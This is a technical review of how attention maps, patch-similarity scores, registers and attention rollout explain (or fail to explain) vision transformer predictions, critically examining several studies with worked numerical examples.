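$$s_p = \frac{x_p \cdot x_{\text{CLS}}}{\lVert x_p \rVert \, \lVert x_{\text{CLS}} \rVert}$$

The division removes the effect of length, so a token doesn't score higher just because its norm is high. Point-in-Box is the percentage of photographs in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. Shi and colleagues used ImageNet validation photographs with a single annotated object. They compared vision transformers with ResNets, which are convolutional networks. ResNets have no [CLS] token, so the comparison used the average of a ResNet's final feature grid instead.

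| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high norms without raising Point-in-Box, so high norms can't be the main reason the best-matching patch so often misses the object. However, the table leaves out DINOv2, where registers had produced their largest gain in object discovery.

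The comparison also lacks a random baseline. If the average box covers 40% of the photograph, a patch chosen at random lands inside it 40% of the time. A score of 42.7 would then mean that patch scores carry almost no information about the object's location, rather than that they favor the background. Shi and colleagues do show separately that background patches dominate the highest scores, which supports their interpretation.

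The training curves leave the same doubt. Point-in-Box for a ViT-B/16 rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44, while classification accuracy kept improving. High-norm tokens in DINOv2 appeared only after a third of training, so the low score seems to precede them. But a network early in training has learned little about objects, so it has little object information to spread. The flat score may mean only that training never aligned the patch tokens with [CLS].

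In a network that classifies from [CLS], no later layer uses the final vectors of the patch tokens, so the loss does not depend on them and ordinary training does not force them to resemble the [CLS] vector. A ResNet's global vector, however, is the average of the local vectors it is compared with. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of network.

### Hiding the best-matching patches

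Shi and colleagues then tested whether the prediction depends on the highest-scoring patches. They ranked each photograph's patches by patch score, masked some of them in the input, and reran a label-trained ViT-B/16. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy and could raise it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% cut accuracy by up to 60%.

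The patches most similar to [CLS] are largely ones whose pixels the network can do without, so reading patch scores as a heatmap of importance would get the order backwards. Their resemblance to [CLS] must come from information that reached their tokens from elsewhere. This agrees with the aircraft probe on DINOv2, which could identify the airliner from the token of a sky patch.

The paper describes the result as evidence that the network relies on the background, but this doesn't distinguish between a patch's pixels and its token. Masking a patch removes its pixels, but its token still passes through the network and can still collect information from the object. The experiment shows that the prediction hardly needs the masked pixels, but not whether the network needs their tokens to store or process information. Testing that requires changing the tokens inside the network.

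### Larger patches and shorter reach

Two further experiments tested the proposed causes by changing the training. In the first, Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-Base with 28×28-pixel patches instead of 16×16, which lowered the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. They present the experiment as a test of coarse supervision, although both networks learned from the same image-level labels. The larger patches also cut the number of tokens from 196 to 64, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of less background.

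The second experiment limited how far information can travel in a ViT-Small by replacing global attention with attention inside small windows, either in four layers or in all of them.

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

This is better evidence, because the score rises as the restriction tightens, as the account predicts. Using windows in every layer raised Point-in-Box by 9.7 points and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Using them in four layers raised Point-in-Box by only 2 points, which is less than the difference between this ViT-Small and the ViT-Base networks in the other experiments. The clusters that Baxevanakis and colleagues saw in Swin also fit the account, since Swin too confines attention to windows and its high-norm tokens fall on meaningful parts of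 the image.

The losses in accuracy suggest that exchanging information across the whole image helps the network classify, even if it makes individual patch tokens harder to interpret. "Lazy" therefore seems a misleading description.

### Building [CLS] from selected patches

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, avoids most of this drawback. For each entry of the image vector, it selects the *K* patch tokens whose values in that entry change least when a filter smooths each token across its entries, and averages those values. Shi and colleagues assume that object patches change less under this smoothing than background patches do.

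With LaSt-ViT, Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for the label-trained network, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. (The paper gives the unmodified DINO network 45.3 in one table and 44.5 in another.) The high norms also disappeared. Registers removed the high norms too but left Point-in-Box low, and this difference is the strongest argument that high norms are the symptom. However, the new way of building [CLS] may affect the norms and Point-in-Box separately.

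An ablation on a label-trained ViT-B/32 answers part of the objection about ResNets. LaSt-ViT with seven selected patches per entry had an object-discovery score of 32.1 on VOC 2007, while ordinary averaging of all 49 patches scored 15.3. ImageNet accuracy was similar, at 64.8% and 64.3% respectively. If patch tokens matched the image vector better merely because that vector is their average, ordinary averaging should have been enough, so the choice of patches matters, at least for this task.

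The remedy requires training. For the CLIP models, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned published networks on image-text pairs, which takes far more work than adding a test-time register.

### DINO's low score and its good maps

DINO is the hardest case for the idea that one fault causes all these artifacts. Its Point-in-Box score of 45.3 is only 2.6 points above that of the label-trained network, although its attention maps overlap with objects far better. Patch scores differ from attention weights, although Shi and colleagues describe them as showing where [CLS] "looks". An attention weight compares a query with a key, through matrices learned for that purpose, before the last layer updates the tokens, whereas a patch score compares two output vectors after the update. [CLS] can therefore give one patch a high attention weight and still end up more similar to another.

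Point-in-Box also depends only on a map's highest-scoring patch. Suppose the 60 patches of a dog all score 0.80, one patch of grass scores 0.81, and the rest score 0.30. The map outlines the dog almost perfectly, but it fails Point-in-Box.

In another test in the same paper, Shi and colleagues made masks by keeping every patch that scored above the image's average, then compared the masks with human outlines on PASCAL VOC12. DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 47.7, while a network of the same size trained with labels scored 29.5. This suggests that DINO's patch scores separate objects from background fairly well, even though the top patch is often in the wrong place.

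In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) agrees that high norms alone don't explain why patch features deteriorate during long training, and also blames the spread of global information through patch tokens. But Su reports that features from shallow layers can align better with the foreground than deeper features and still perform worse, so a higher Point-in-Box score is not enough to show that a network's patch tokens have improved.

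Shi and colleagues also attribute DINO's lack of high-norm tokens to its small local crops, which give the network a more local training signal. DINOv2 trains on such crops too, as Baxevanakis and colleagues note, yet its large versions have high-norm tokens. Local crops may therefore help prevent high norms, but they can't be sufficient.

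## Clean maps that miss where global information comes from

Registers make attention maps cleaner by taking over information about the whole image. [CLS] can then collect that information from the registers, but a map over the patches leaves the registers out. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured how much patches and registers each add to the image vector in DINOv2. In the two smaller networks, the patches alone reproduced the full result almost perfectly. In the largest network, the registers alone came closer to the full result than the patches did.

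### Splitting the last layer's output

Anyone who reads a [CLS] map as an account of the output assumes that [CLS] draws its content from the patches in proportion to the weights. Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. In a network with registers, the last layer's attention output for [CLS] has two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register part}}$$

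Here *a* is the attention weight that [CLS] gives a token and *v* is the token's value vector. The usual map shows only the weights in the patch part.

Lappe and Giese ran COCO photographs through the four published DINOv2 networks with registers, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention weights over heads and summed them separately for patches and registers. In the small and base networks, most of the weight went to patches, which fits the register shares reported in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. In the large and giant networks, more of it went to registers. In the giant network, [CLS] also put most of its weight on patches in some photographs and almost none in others.

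Suppose a photograph has 256 patches, 60 of which show a dog, and 70% of [CLS]'s attention weight goes to four registers. Whoever draws the map drops the registers and rescales the remaining 30% to add up to one.

| Tokens (invented numbers) | Actual share of attention | Share on the rescaled map |
|---|---|---|
| Four registers | 70% | not drawn |
| 60 dog patches | 24% | 80% |
| 196 background patches | 6% | 20% |

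On the map, the dog appears to receive 80% of the attention, and each dog patch is 3.4 times as bright as the average patch. Each dog patch's actual weight is only 0.4%, about what every token would get if [CLS] spread its attention evenly over all 260. A network that gave the registers nothing and the dog 80% would produce the same map. Rescaling preserves the patches' order, so the map still shows correctly which patches receive more weight than others. Printing the registers' share of attention next to the map would show how much is missing.

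### The output with one kind of token removed

The registers could still contribute little if, like attention sinks, they have short value vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that registers move the sink away from background patches but don't eliminate it. Lappe and Giese therefore computed the last layer's output twice more, once with the attention weights on all registers set to zero and once with those on all patches set to zero. They left the skip connection out of this comparison and studied it separately.

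To compare the outputs, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\;\text{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

Each row of *X* is the full output for one photograph, and each row of *Y* is the patch-only or register-only output, after subtracting the average row. The product of *X* and its transpose contains the similarity between every pair of photographs. CKA is 1 if both sets of vectors arrange the photographs in the same way, and close to 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated.

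In the small and base networks, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match became much worse as the networks grew, and in the giant network the register-only output matched it better. ImageNet photographs gave the same results as COCO.

A little algebra shows why this matters for maps. If *P* and *R* are the patch and register parts for all photographs, then

$$XX^{\top} = PP^{\top} + RR^{\top} + PR^{\top} + RP^{\top}$$

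A map of patch weights can help explain only the first term. In the giant network, that term arranges the photographs differently from the full output, so the map does little to explain why the network treats two photographs as similar.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the patch-only and register-only outputs of other photographs. It did poorly on patch-only output in the large and giant networks. This can't establish their conclusion that information about the class does not come from the patches. Because the classifier was trained on full outputs, it would miss class information that the patch part holds in directions the classifier hadn't learned to use. A second classifier trained on patch-only output would show whether the information is there.

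Their most extreme example is a photograph for which the giant network produced a clean attention map. The cosine similarity between the patch part and the total output was −0.0092, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. This can happen if the patch part is very short, or if the register part cancels whatever the patches add in the output's direction. Either way, the patches together contributed almost nothing by Cunningham and Cirone's measure, which counts only the part of a vector that lies along the output. Lappe and Giese note that not every photograph shows such a large gap.

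### [CLS] as its own register

A network without registers still has one token that belongs to no patch and passes through every layer, namely [CLS]. The skip connection carries its earlier content forward, so the output of the last attention step is

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + a_{\text{CLS}}\, v_{\text{CLS}} + x_{\text{CLS}}$$

where *x* is the [CLS] vector that entered the layer. No attention weight belongs to that last term, so even a map that included every token would leave it out.

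Lappe and Giese measured the lengths of the patch part and the skip part in the original DINOv2 networks, which have no registers. Both parts contributed in the three smaller networks, but the skip part dominated in the giant one. The giant network's [CLS] vector approached its final value gradually and was already very similar to it one layer before the end, whereas in the other three it changed sharply in the last layer.

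Length does not measure direction, but CKA supported the same conclusion, since the patch-only output did not match the full output in the larger networks. This mismatch remained even though the patch-only output already included any global information that [CLS] took from these networks' high-norm patch tokens.

The result weakens one of the reasons for drawing the last layer's map. Ghiasi and colleagues found that a 12-layer ViT-B/16 still classifies most photographs correctly when [CLS] is added only in the last layer. But the giant DINOv2 has 40 layers, and its last one seems to make only small corrections. Lappe and Giese suspect that such networks have more capacity than their training task needs and therefore do most of the processing in earlier layers. This remains a hypothesis, because they compared four trained networks and did not vary capacity on its own.

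*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence* reports a separation in small networks too, but in the opposite direction, from [CLS] to the patches. Setting [CLS] to zero after every layer lowered a small DINOv2's score for labelling image regions by 37.1 points without registers and by 0.7 points with them, so with registers the patch tokens apparently no longer need [CLS]. But the 37.1-point drop may overstate how much the patches depend on [CLS] without registers, just as the same paper found that zeroing registers overstates dependence on their content.

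Lappe and Giese recommend building future networks without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and keeping the patch tokens clean with a penalty like the one in *SINDER*. They did not train such a network, so we can't tell from their work how much accuracy it would lose. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, giving [CLS] and the patches separate weights in some parts of the network and letting them interact only through attention.

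### What the registers hold

If registers supply much of the image vector's content, they must differ from one photograph to the next. At first sight, they differ very little. Just before the last layer of the giant network, the register with the longest vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between photographs. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had found similar values for high-norm patch tokens and concluded that these tokens do not depend on the image.

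Lappe and Giese object that a few enormous entries dominate this comparison. If two vectors share one entry of 300 and their other 767 entries are of size 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 even if the small entries have nothing in common. Layer normalisation multiplies each entry by its own learned factor before attention, and the enormous entries came out much smaller. The matrices that compute keys and values can also filter them out. Registers could therefore pass on information about the individual photograph, though this argument doesn't show that they do.

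Studies of what registers contain have mostly used smaller networks. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the Base version of DINOv2. The autoencoder represents each token as a combination of about eight entries from a learned dictionary of 32,000. The entries specific to registers captured properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur.

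Drexlin and colleagues rebuilt photographs from the tokens of Base-sized DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks, and also tested how well linear probes could predict a photograph's appearance. From the average DINOv2 patch token, a probe explained 73.5% of the variation in mean colour between photographs. Adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. In a separate test with the complete grid of patch tokens, the registers again improved the prediction of mean colour but made no difference to the prediction of finer variation across the image. Registers taken from other photographs did not help, so the gain came from content specific to the image.

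This work partly supports Lappe and Giese by showing that registers carry information about the individual photograph. But Drexlin and colleagues recovered mostly colour and texture from the registers, not objects, and it is hard to see how such content could dominate a vector that separates 1,000 classes. They also used encoders of the size at which the patches account for nearly all of the output, so their decoding does not show what the giant network's registers hold.

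The doubt is greater because Sun and colleagues replaced the giant network's registers with averages without lowering its ImageNet accuracy, even though registers dominate that network's attention output.

Both results can be correct. By the last layer, [CLS] may already hold the class information and carry it to the output through the skip connection, which the comparison of patches and registers left out. The registers' contribution can also vary between photographs when the registers themselves do not, because their weight varies. For example, a constant value vector of length 10 adds a vector of length 9 if its weight is 0.9 and of length 3 if its weight is 0.3. CKA subtracts the average but keeps this variation, and in the giant network the weight on registers varied a great deal. Repeating the CKA test with averaged register values and the original weights could separate the two effects.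 Until then, it is safer to conclude that a last-layer map of the giant network omits most of what shapes the output, but that the information about objects may come through [CLS] itself rather than the registers.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, describe the registers differently. They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of the small DINOv2 networks and reported that register features correspond to high-level concepts, while features of the patch tokens with the largest norms correspond to background and texture. The evidence is weak, because they labelled each feature by having a vision-language model caption the patches that activated it most, and a register doesn't correspond to any patch. DINOv2 Small also has no clear group of high-norm tokens to compare with the registers.

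Their intervention doesn't support the labels either. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity to the original output by 48.17%, and removing the five least active lowered it by 47.05%. If particular concepts mattered, the two drops should differ more. Varma and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently strong disturbance of the registers causes the same general failure.

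### Whether earlier layers could recover the route

Defenders of attention maps can reasonably reply that registers start out identical for every image, so anything a register holds about a particular image must have come from the patches through attention. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) bases its method on the fact that only attention moves information between tokens. On this view, the last-layer map is incomplete but not misleading, and the attention weights of earlier layers could supply the rest. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers, is one attempt to do so.

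The premise is sound, but it guarantees only that a route exists, and the route is hard to trace. Darcet and colleagues' published maps of what registers attend to come from the last layer. [CLS] reads the registers as they enter that layer, so it never receives what they collect there. The relevant attention happens earlier and over many layers. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* reports that in the small DINOv2 with registers, about 20% of the [CLS] attention weight already goes to registers by layer 6. Patches, registers and [CLS] also exchange information with one another throughout these layers, so a patch may pass a register information it received from the other side of the image.

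Some of this information also comes from no particular location. If a register holds the average colour of a photograph, every patch contributed to it, and a correct map of its sources would be almost uniform.

Another experiment by Drexlin and colleagues gives the defenders some support. They trained a small attention network to predict a photograph's four registers from its final patch tokens. Then they gave an image decoder the true patch tokens along with registers from different sources, and compared the decoder's errors.

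| Registers given to the decoder | Perceptual error | Error in mean colour (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own | 0.1044 | 0.57 |
| Predicted from its patch tokens | 0.1121 | 1.64 |
| Average over the training photographs | 0.1289 | 4.51 |
| Predicted for another photograph | 0.1333 | 6.25 |

Using the true registers instead of the average reduces perceptual error, and the predicted registers achieved about two thirds of that reduction. Much of the information this decoder uses from the registers is therefore also available in the patch tokens. This does not show that the information reached the registers by a route that attention weights could reveal, because the patches may have received some of it from the registers by the last layer.

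To show that earlier layers recover the route, researchers would have to intervene in a large network with registers. They could pick two groups of patches that look equally bright on the last-layer map but rank very differently on a multi-layer map. Then they could stop the registers from collecting information from one group at a time in the early and middle layers, and measure how much the final [CLS] vector changes. If the multi-layer map is right, blocking the higher-ranked group should change [CLS] more, and this should hold across many photographs. They would need to give the blocked tokens average values instead of zeros, since zeros can themselves cause damage. A similar test with [CLS] in place of the registers would cover the skip connection.

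Another experiment could test whether the registers carry information about objects. Researchers could replace the dog in a photograph with a cat, run both versions through the network, and insert only the cat version's registers into the last layer of the dog version. If [CLS] then moves clearly towards the cat, the registers carried information about the animal. If it hardly moves, tracing the registers back to their patches would reveal little about how the network recognised the dog.

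The tracing should use contributions rather than attention weights, because weights ignore the length and direction of the value vectors. *TraceCLIP* (2026) provides part of the method. It splits the attention update of [CLS] in a chosen layer into one vector per patch and head, after applying the value and output matrices. It keeps only the vectors from image patches, so tracing information through the registers would also require adding the register terms and decomposing the registers' own updates in earlier layers.

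## Attention rollout, which combines all layers

A last-layer map shows which tokens [CLS] attends to, but not where those tokens got their content. Attention rollout estimates this by multiplying the attention matrices of all the layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method for text. A few months later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to draw heatmaps for ViT-L/16 and concluded from them that the network "attends to image regions that are semantically relevant for classification". They supported this with example images but did not measure how well the maps matched objects or predictions.

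### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema treat an attention weight as the proportion of information that one token passes to another. If [CLS] takes half of its content from one patch, and that patch earlier took half of its own from a second patch, then a quarter of the content of [CLS] came from the second patch by this route. Rollout adds up all such routes:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix *W*.
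2. Mix *W* equally with the identity matrix *I*, in which every token attends only to itself. This allows for the skip connection.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with each later layer on the left.
4. Take the [CLS] row of the product and draw its patch entries over the image.

$$\tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

The skip connection adds the incoming token to the attention output, which corresponds to the matrix *W* + *I*. Each row of this matrix sums to two, so multiplying by 0.5 brings the sum back to one. The factor is not based on any measurement of how much the attention output and the incoming token each contribute.

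For example, suppose a network has two layers and three tokens, [CLS], p1 and p2. In layer 1, p1 attends only to p2, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, [CLS] attends only to p1. Rollout multiplies the [CLS] row of layer 2 by the matrix of layer 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

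Half of the final [CLS] token is its own earlier content. The other half comes from p1, which by then is an equal mix of the original p1 and p2.

| Map | [CLS] | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout without the identity matrix | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last-layer map misses p2 completely. Leaving out the identity matrix causes the opposite error, because all the weight then passes through p1 to p2. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe averaging the heads and multiplying the matrices, but not adding the identity, so it is unclear which version they used.

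If p1 were a register instead of a patch, the last-layer map would show no weight on the image, while rollout would still assign 0.25 to p2. This gives rollout an advantage in networks where [CLS] gets much of its information through registers.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. Rollout's ranking of words had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for last-layer attention. On a larger model that classifies sentiment, both measures had very low correlations with the input gradients, 0.13 and 0.09. They did not test rollout on images, and they warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

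"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. A route's strength is its smallest weight, instead of the product of its weights as in rollout. Flow did slightly better than rollout in some of the paper's tests, but its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square. By the paper's formulas, flow needs about 470,000 times as much computation as rollout for a ViT-Base.

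### The fixed share of the skip connection

The equal split between attention and the skip connection can determine which patch looks brighter. If the skip connection supplies a share *s* of each updated token, the two-layer example gives *s* to [CLS], *s*(1 − *s*) to p1 and (1 − *s*)² to p2.

| Share of the skip connection | [CLS] | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
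| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

With a share of 0.2, p2 is four times as bright as p1. With a share of 0.8, it is a quarter as bright.

The measurements by Raghu and colleagues do not support an equal split. The relative size of the skip connection changed with depth, in opposite directions for [CLS] and the patch tokens, so a realistic share would have to vary by layer and by token.

The error can be large in deep networks. The equal split puts exactly half of the weight in a [CLS] rollout through the last layer's attention, however little that layer does. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, Lappe and Giese found that [CLS] was already very close to its final value one layer before the end. Rollout would still assign half of the result to the last layer's attention.

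### Heads, values, MLPs and signs

Averaging the heads hides which information a later layer uses. Suppose that two heads in layer 1 copy information into p1, one the colour of p2 and the other the colour of p3. If [CLS] later uses only the colour of p2, p3 has no influence, but the averaged matrix gives p2 and p3 equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. They note that one can also analyse heads separately, but must then account for how the rest of the layer mixes their outputs.

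Rollout also ignores the value vectors. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) gives this as the reason raw attention cannot provide a valid explanation. If the vector that p1 contributes in layer 2 is a tenth as long as the [CLS] vector it joins, it makes up about 9% of the sum of their lengths, not half. Rollout repeats this error with each layer it multiplies in.

Rollout leaves out the MLPs. An MLP cannot move information between patches, but it can change how much of a token's earlier content still matters. In OpenCLIP, the layer 6 MLP adds such a long vector to some tokens that their original content may hardly matter afterwards, yet rollout still assigns weight to the patches where those tokens started.

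All the weights in a rollout are positive, so it can't subtract evidence against a class. Suppose information from p2 reaches [CLS] by two routes, one of which raises the score for "dog" by as much as the other lowers it. The net effect is zero, but rollout adds the two routes together and makes p2 bright. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes this objection and also points out that rollout gives the same map for every class. A photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, has one map for both animals. Rollout never uses the final classifier, so replacing the classifier with one trained to recognise something else would not change the map.

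### How one high-attention token takes over the map

Errors from a high-attention token can grow with each multiplication. This happens in the two-layer example if we add a patch of sky, p3. In both layers, p3 attends only to itself, and every other token gives 80% of its attention to p3 and divides the remaining 20% as before. The [CLS] row of the rollout is then 0.30 for [CLS], 0.05 for p1, 0.01 for p2 and 0.64 for p3. The table shows the patch weights rescaled to add up to one.

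| Map over the patches | p1 | p2 | p3 (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Here rollout makes the sky even brighter, although it was supposed to reveal the contribution of p2. In each layer, the other tokens give p3 80% of their attention, which the skip connection halves to 40%, so they keep 60% of the weight they had. After 12 such layers, p3 would hold 99.8% of the total. Even if every other token gave p3 just 10% of its attention in each layer, p3 would end up with 46% after 12 layers.

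This calculation assumes that p3 attends only to itself. If it attended to other patches, rollout would pass some of its weight on to them. Real high-attention tokens may also appear only partway through the network, so the effect has fewer layers to build up. But if such a token is an attention sink with a short value vector, its contribution is small in every layer, and rollout multiplies the attention weights that overstate that contribution.

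Multiplication also makes the maps of different query tokens more alike, because each row of the product is a weighted average of the rows from earlier layers. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, describe the result as over-smoothing, where all tokens appear about equally important. But similar rows aren't always flat; in the sky example, they all concentrate on p3.

*RaViTT* (Quezada, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) shows what may be a real case. The researchers used rollout to compare a ViT-S/16 with a version trained on patches from random positions. On a photograph from the class "cowboy hat", the ordinary network's map had two bright spots unrelated to the hat, which the other map lacked. They did not measure norms or value vectors, so the cause is unknown. Their second network also used 784 overlapping patches instead of 196 separate ones, and adding up the weights of overlapping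 patches could by itself smooth out a spot.

### Maximum, minimum and discarded weights

Programmers have changed rollout to get cleaner pictures. The public code repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* offers the maximum or minimum over heads instead of the average, and can also discard the lowest weights in each layer. It recommends either the minimum, or the maximum with discarding, based on how the example maps look.

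Taking the maximum across heads keeps a connection that appears in any head, while taking the minimum keeps only those that appear in every head. The minimum can therefore suppress a bright spot that appears in only some heads. It would not remove the spots that Darcet and colleagues found in a DINOv2 ViT-L, since those appeared in every head.

These options also change the skip connection's share, at least in *vit_explainability*, a module of Orobix's Quadra library. The code combines the heads, adds the identity matrix, and rescales each row to sum to one. Suppose a layer has two heads, and a token's weights on two other patches are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first head and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second.

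| Combination | Combined weights | Share of the skip connection after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.83 |

In the two-layer example, such a change reversed the order of p1 and p2. A cleaner map may therefore result from a different assumption about the skip connection rather than a better choice of heads.

Discarding low weights has a similar side effect. By default, the Orobix code sets the lowest 90% of weights across the whole matrix to zero. With 197 tokens, about 3,900 of 38,809 weights remain, or 20 per row on average. A token that spreads its attention evenly may lose all its weights, in which case rescaling leaves it attending only to itself. A high-attention token keeps its weights because they are large. A comment in the code describes an exemption for the class token, but the code doesn't implement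 it.

The default settings also use only four layers, to limit the load on the graphics card. In a 12-layer network, these are layers 7, 8, 11 and 12. According to the documentation, using all layers gives the best maps.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the class

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's multiplication but replaced the attention weights. Their first method used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score of the chosen class and divides it backwards through the network. At each step, every input receives a share proportional to its contribution.

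Skip connections can cause LRP to assign relevances much larger than their sum. For example, if one branch contributes 101 and the other −100, the sum is 1, but LRP assigns the branches relevances of 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues added a rescaling step that keeps these values bounded and preserves their total. They then multiplied each attention weight's relevance by the weight's gradient, which measures how the class score would respond to a small change in that weight. They set negative products to zero, averaged over heads, added the identity matrix and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

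Three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped LRP and used the attention weights directly. For a class score *y*, each layer now has the matrix

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h} \odot A_h \right)^{+}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. A relevance matrix *R* starts as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it:

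$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

The [CLS] row of the final *R* is the map. This method is easier to implement than LRP, which needs special code for every type of layer. The two versions gave very similar results on ViT-Base.

The gradient brings in much of what rollout leaves out. Since a head's output is the weighted sum of its value vectors, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

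where *o* is the head's output and *v* is a value vector. Multiplying by the attention weight estimates how much the vector that token *j* contributes to token *i* raises the class score. The estimate depends on the length and direction of the value vector, and on everything that later layers do with it.

| Assumption of rollout | In the 2021 method |
|---|---|
| Skip connection gets half the weight | Replaced by a fixed weight of 1, also not measured |
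| All heads count equally | Dropped |
| Values do not matter | Dropped |
| MLPs do not matter | Partly dropped, since the gradient passes through later MLPs |
| All contributions are positive | Partly dropped, since negative ones are removed but not subtracted |
| One map serves all classes | Dropped |

In the two-layer example with one head, suppose the gradient for the class "dog" is 0.2 on the weight from p1 to p2 in layer 1, 0.5 on the weight from [CLS] to p1 in layer 2, and zero on all other weights. After layer 1, the row for p1 contains 1 for itself and 0.2 for p2. After layer 2, the [CLS] row contains 1 for itself, 0.5 for p1 and 0.1 for p2. If the layer 2 gradient is negative for "cat", both patches get zero on the "cat" map.

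The rule handles indirect routes less well. The gradient in layer 1 already accounts for what layer 2 does with p1, so multiplying by the layer 2 entry counts that step twice. This is why p2 gets 0.1 instead of 0.2. Small gradients shrink p2's share further. If both gradients were ten times smaller, p1 would get 0.05 and p2 only 0.001. As the entries shrink, the map approaches a plain sum of the [CLS] rows from all the layers, and the routes through other tokens almost disappear. Chefer and colleagues recognise that gradients usually reduce the values, and they correct for this in some models that combine images and text, but not in an ordinary vision transformer.

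Removing negative products before averaging can also inflate the result. If one head contributes +0.4 and another −0.4, their effects cancel, but the method gives an average of 0.2.

Chefer and colleagues compared maps from a ViT-Base with outlines drawn by people on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The scores below are mean Jaccard similarities, multiplied by 100.

| Map | Last layer only | All layers |
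|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46.4 | 55.4 (rollout) |
| Gradient times LRP relevance | 59.9 | 62.0 |

Combining layers added nine points to plain attention but only two to the gradient-weighted version. This may be partly because attention is scattered in the late layers of networks trained with labels, as Walmer and colleagues found. Rollout brings in the earlier layers, which follow objects better, but the gradient may already reduce the weight of scattered positions that don't affect the class.

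Su and Luo found the opposite ranking on ImageNet, with an overlap of 0.36 for rollout and 0.20 for the LRP-based method. To make the masks, they kept only patches above the midpoint of each map's range. The LRP-based masks had a precision of 91% but a recall of 22%, so they lay mostly on the object but covered little of it. Chefer and colleagues had used each map's average as the threshold for their pixel-accuracy score, which keeps more of the map than the midpoint does when there are a few strong peaks. These scores measure localisation, whereas deletion tests in both papers favour the gradient-weighted method over rollout.

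The 2021 version also covers networks in which one set of tokens attends to another. Chefer and colleagues tested it on DETR, an object detector of this type, by making masks of the detected objects and scoring them by average precision. Their method scored 13.1 out of 100, last-layer attention 5.6 and rollout 0.1. Rollout was defined only for tokens attending to others in the same set, so they had to extend it, and its score may partly reflect that extension.

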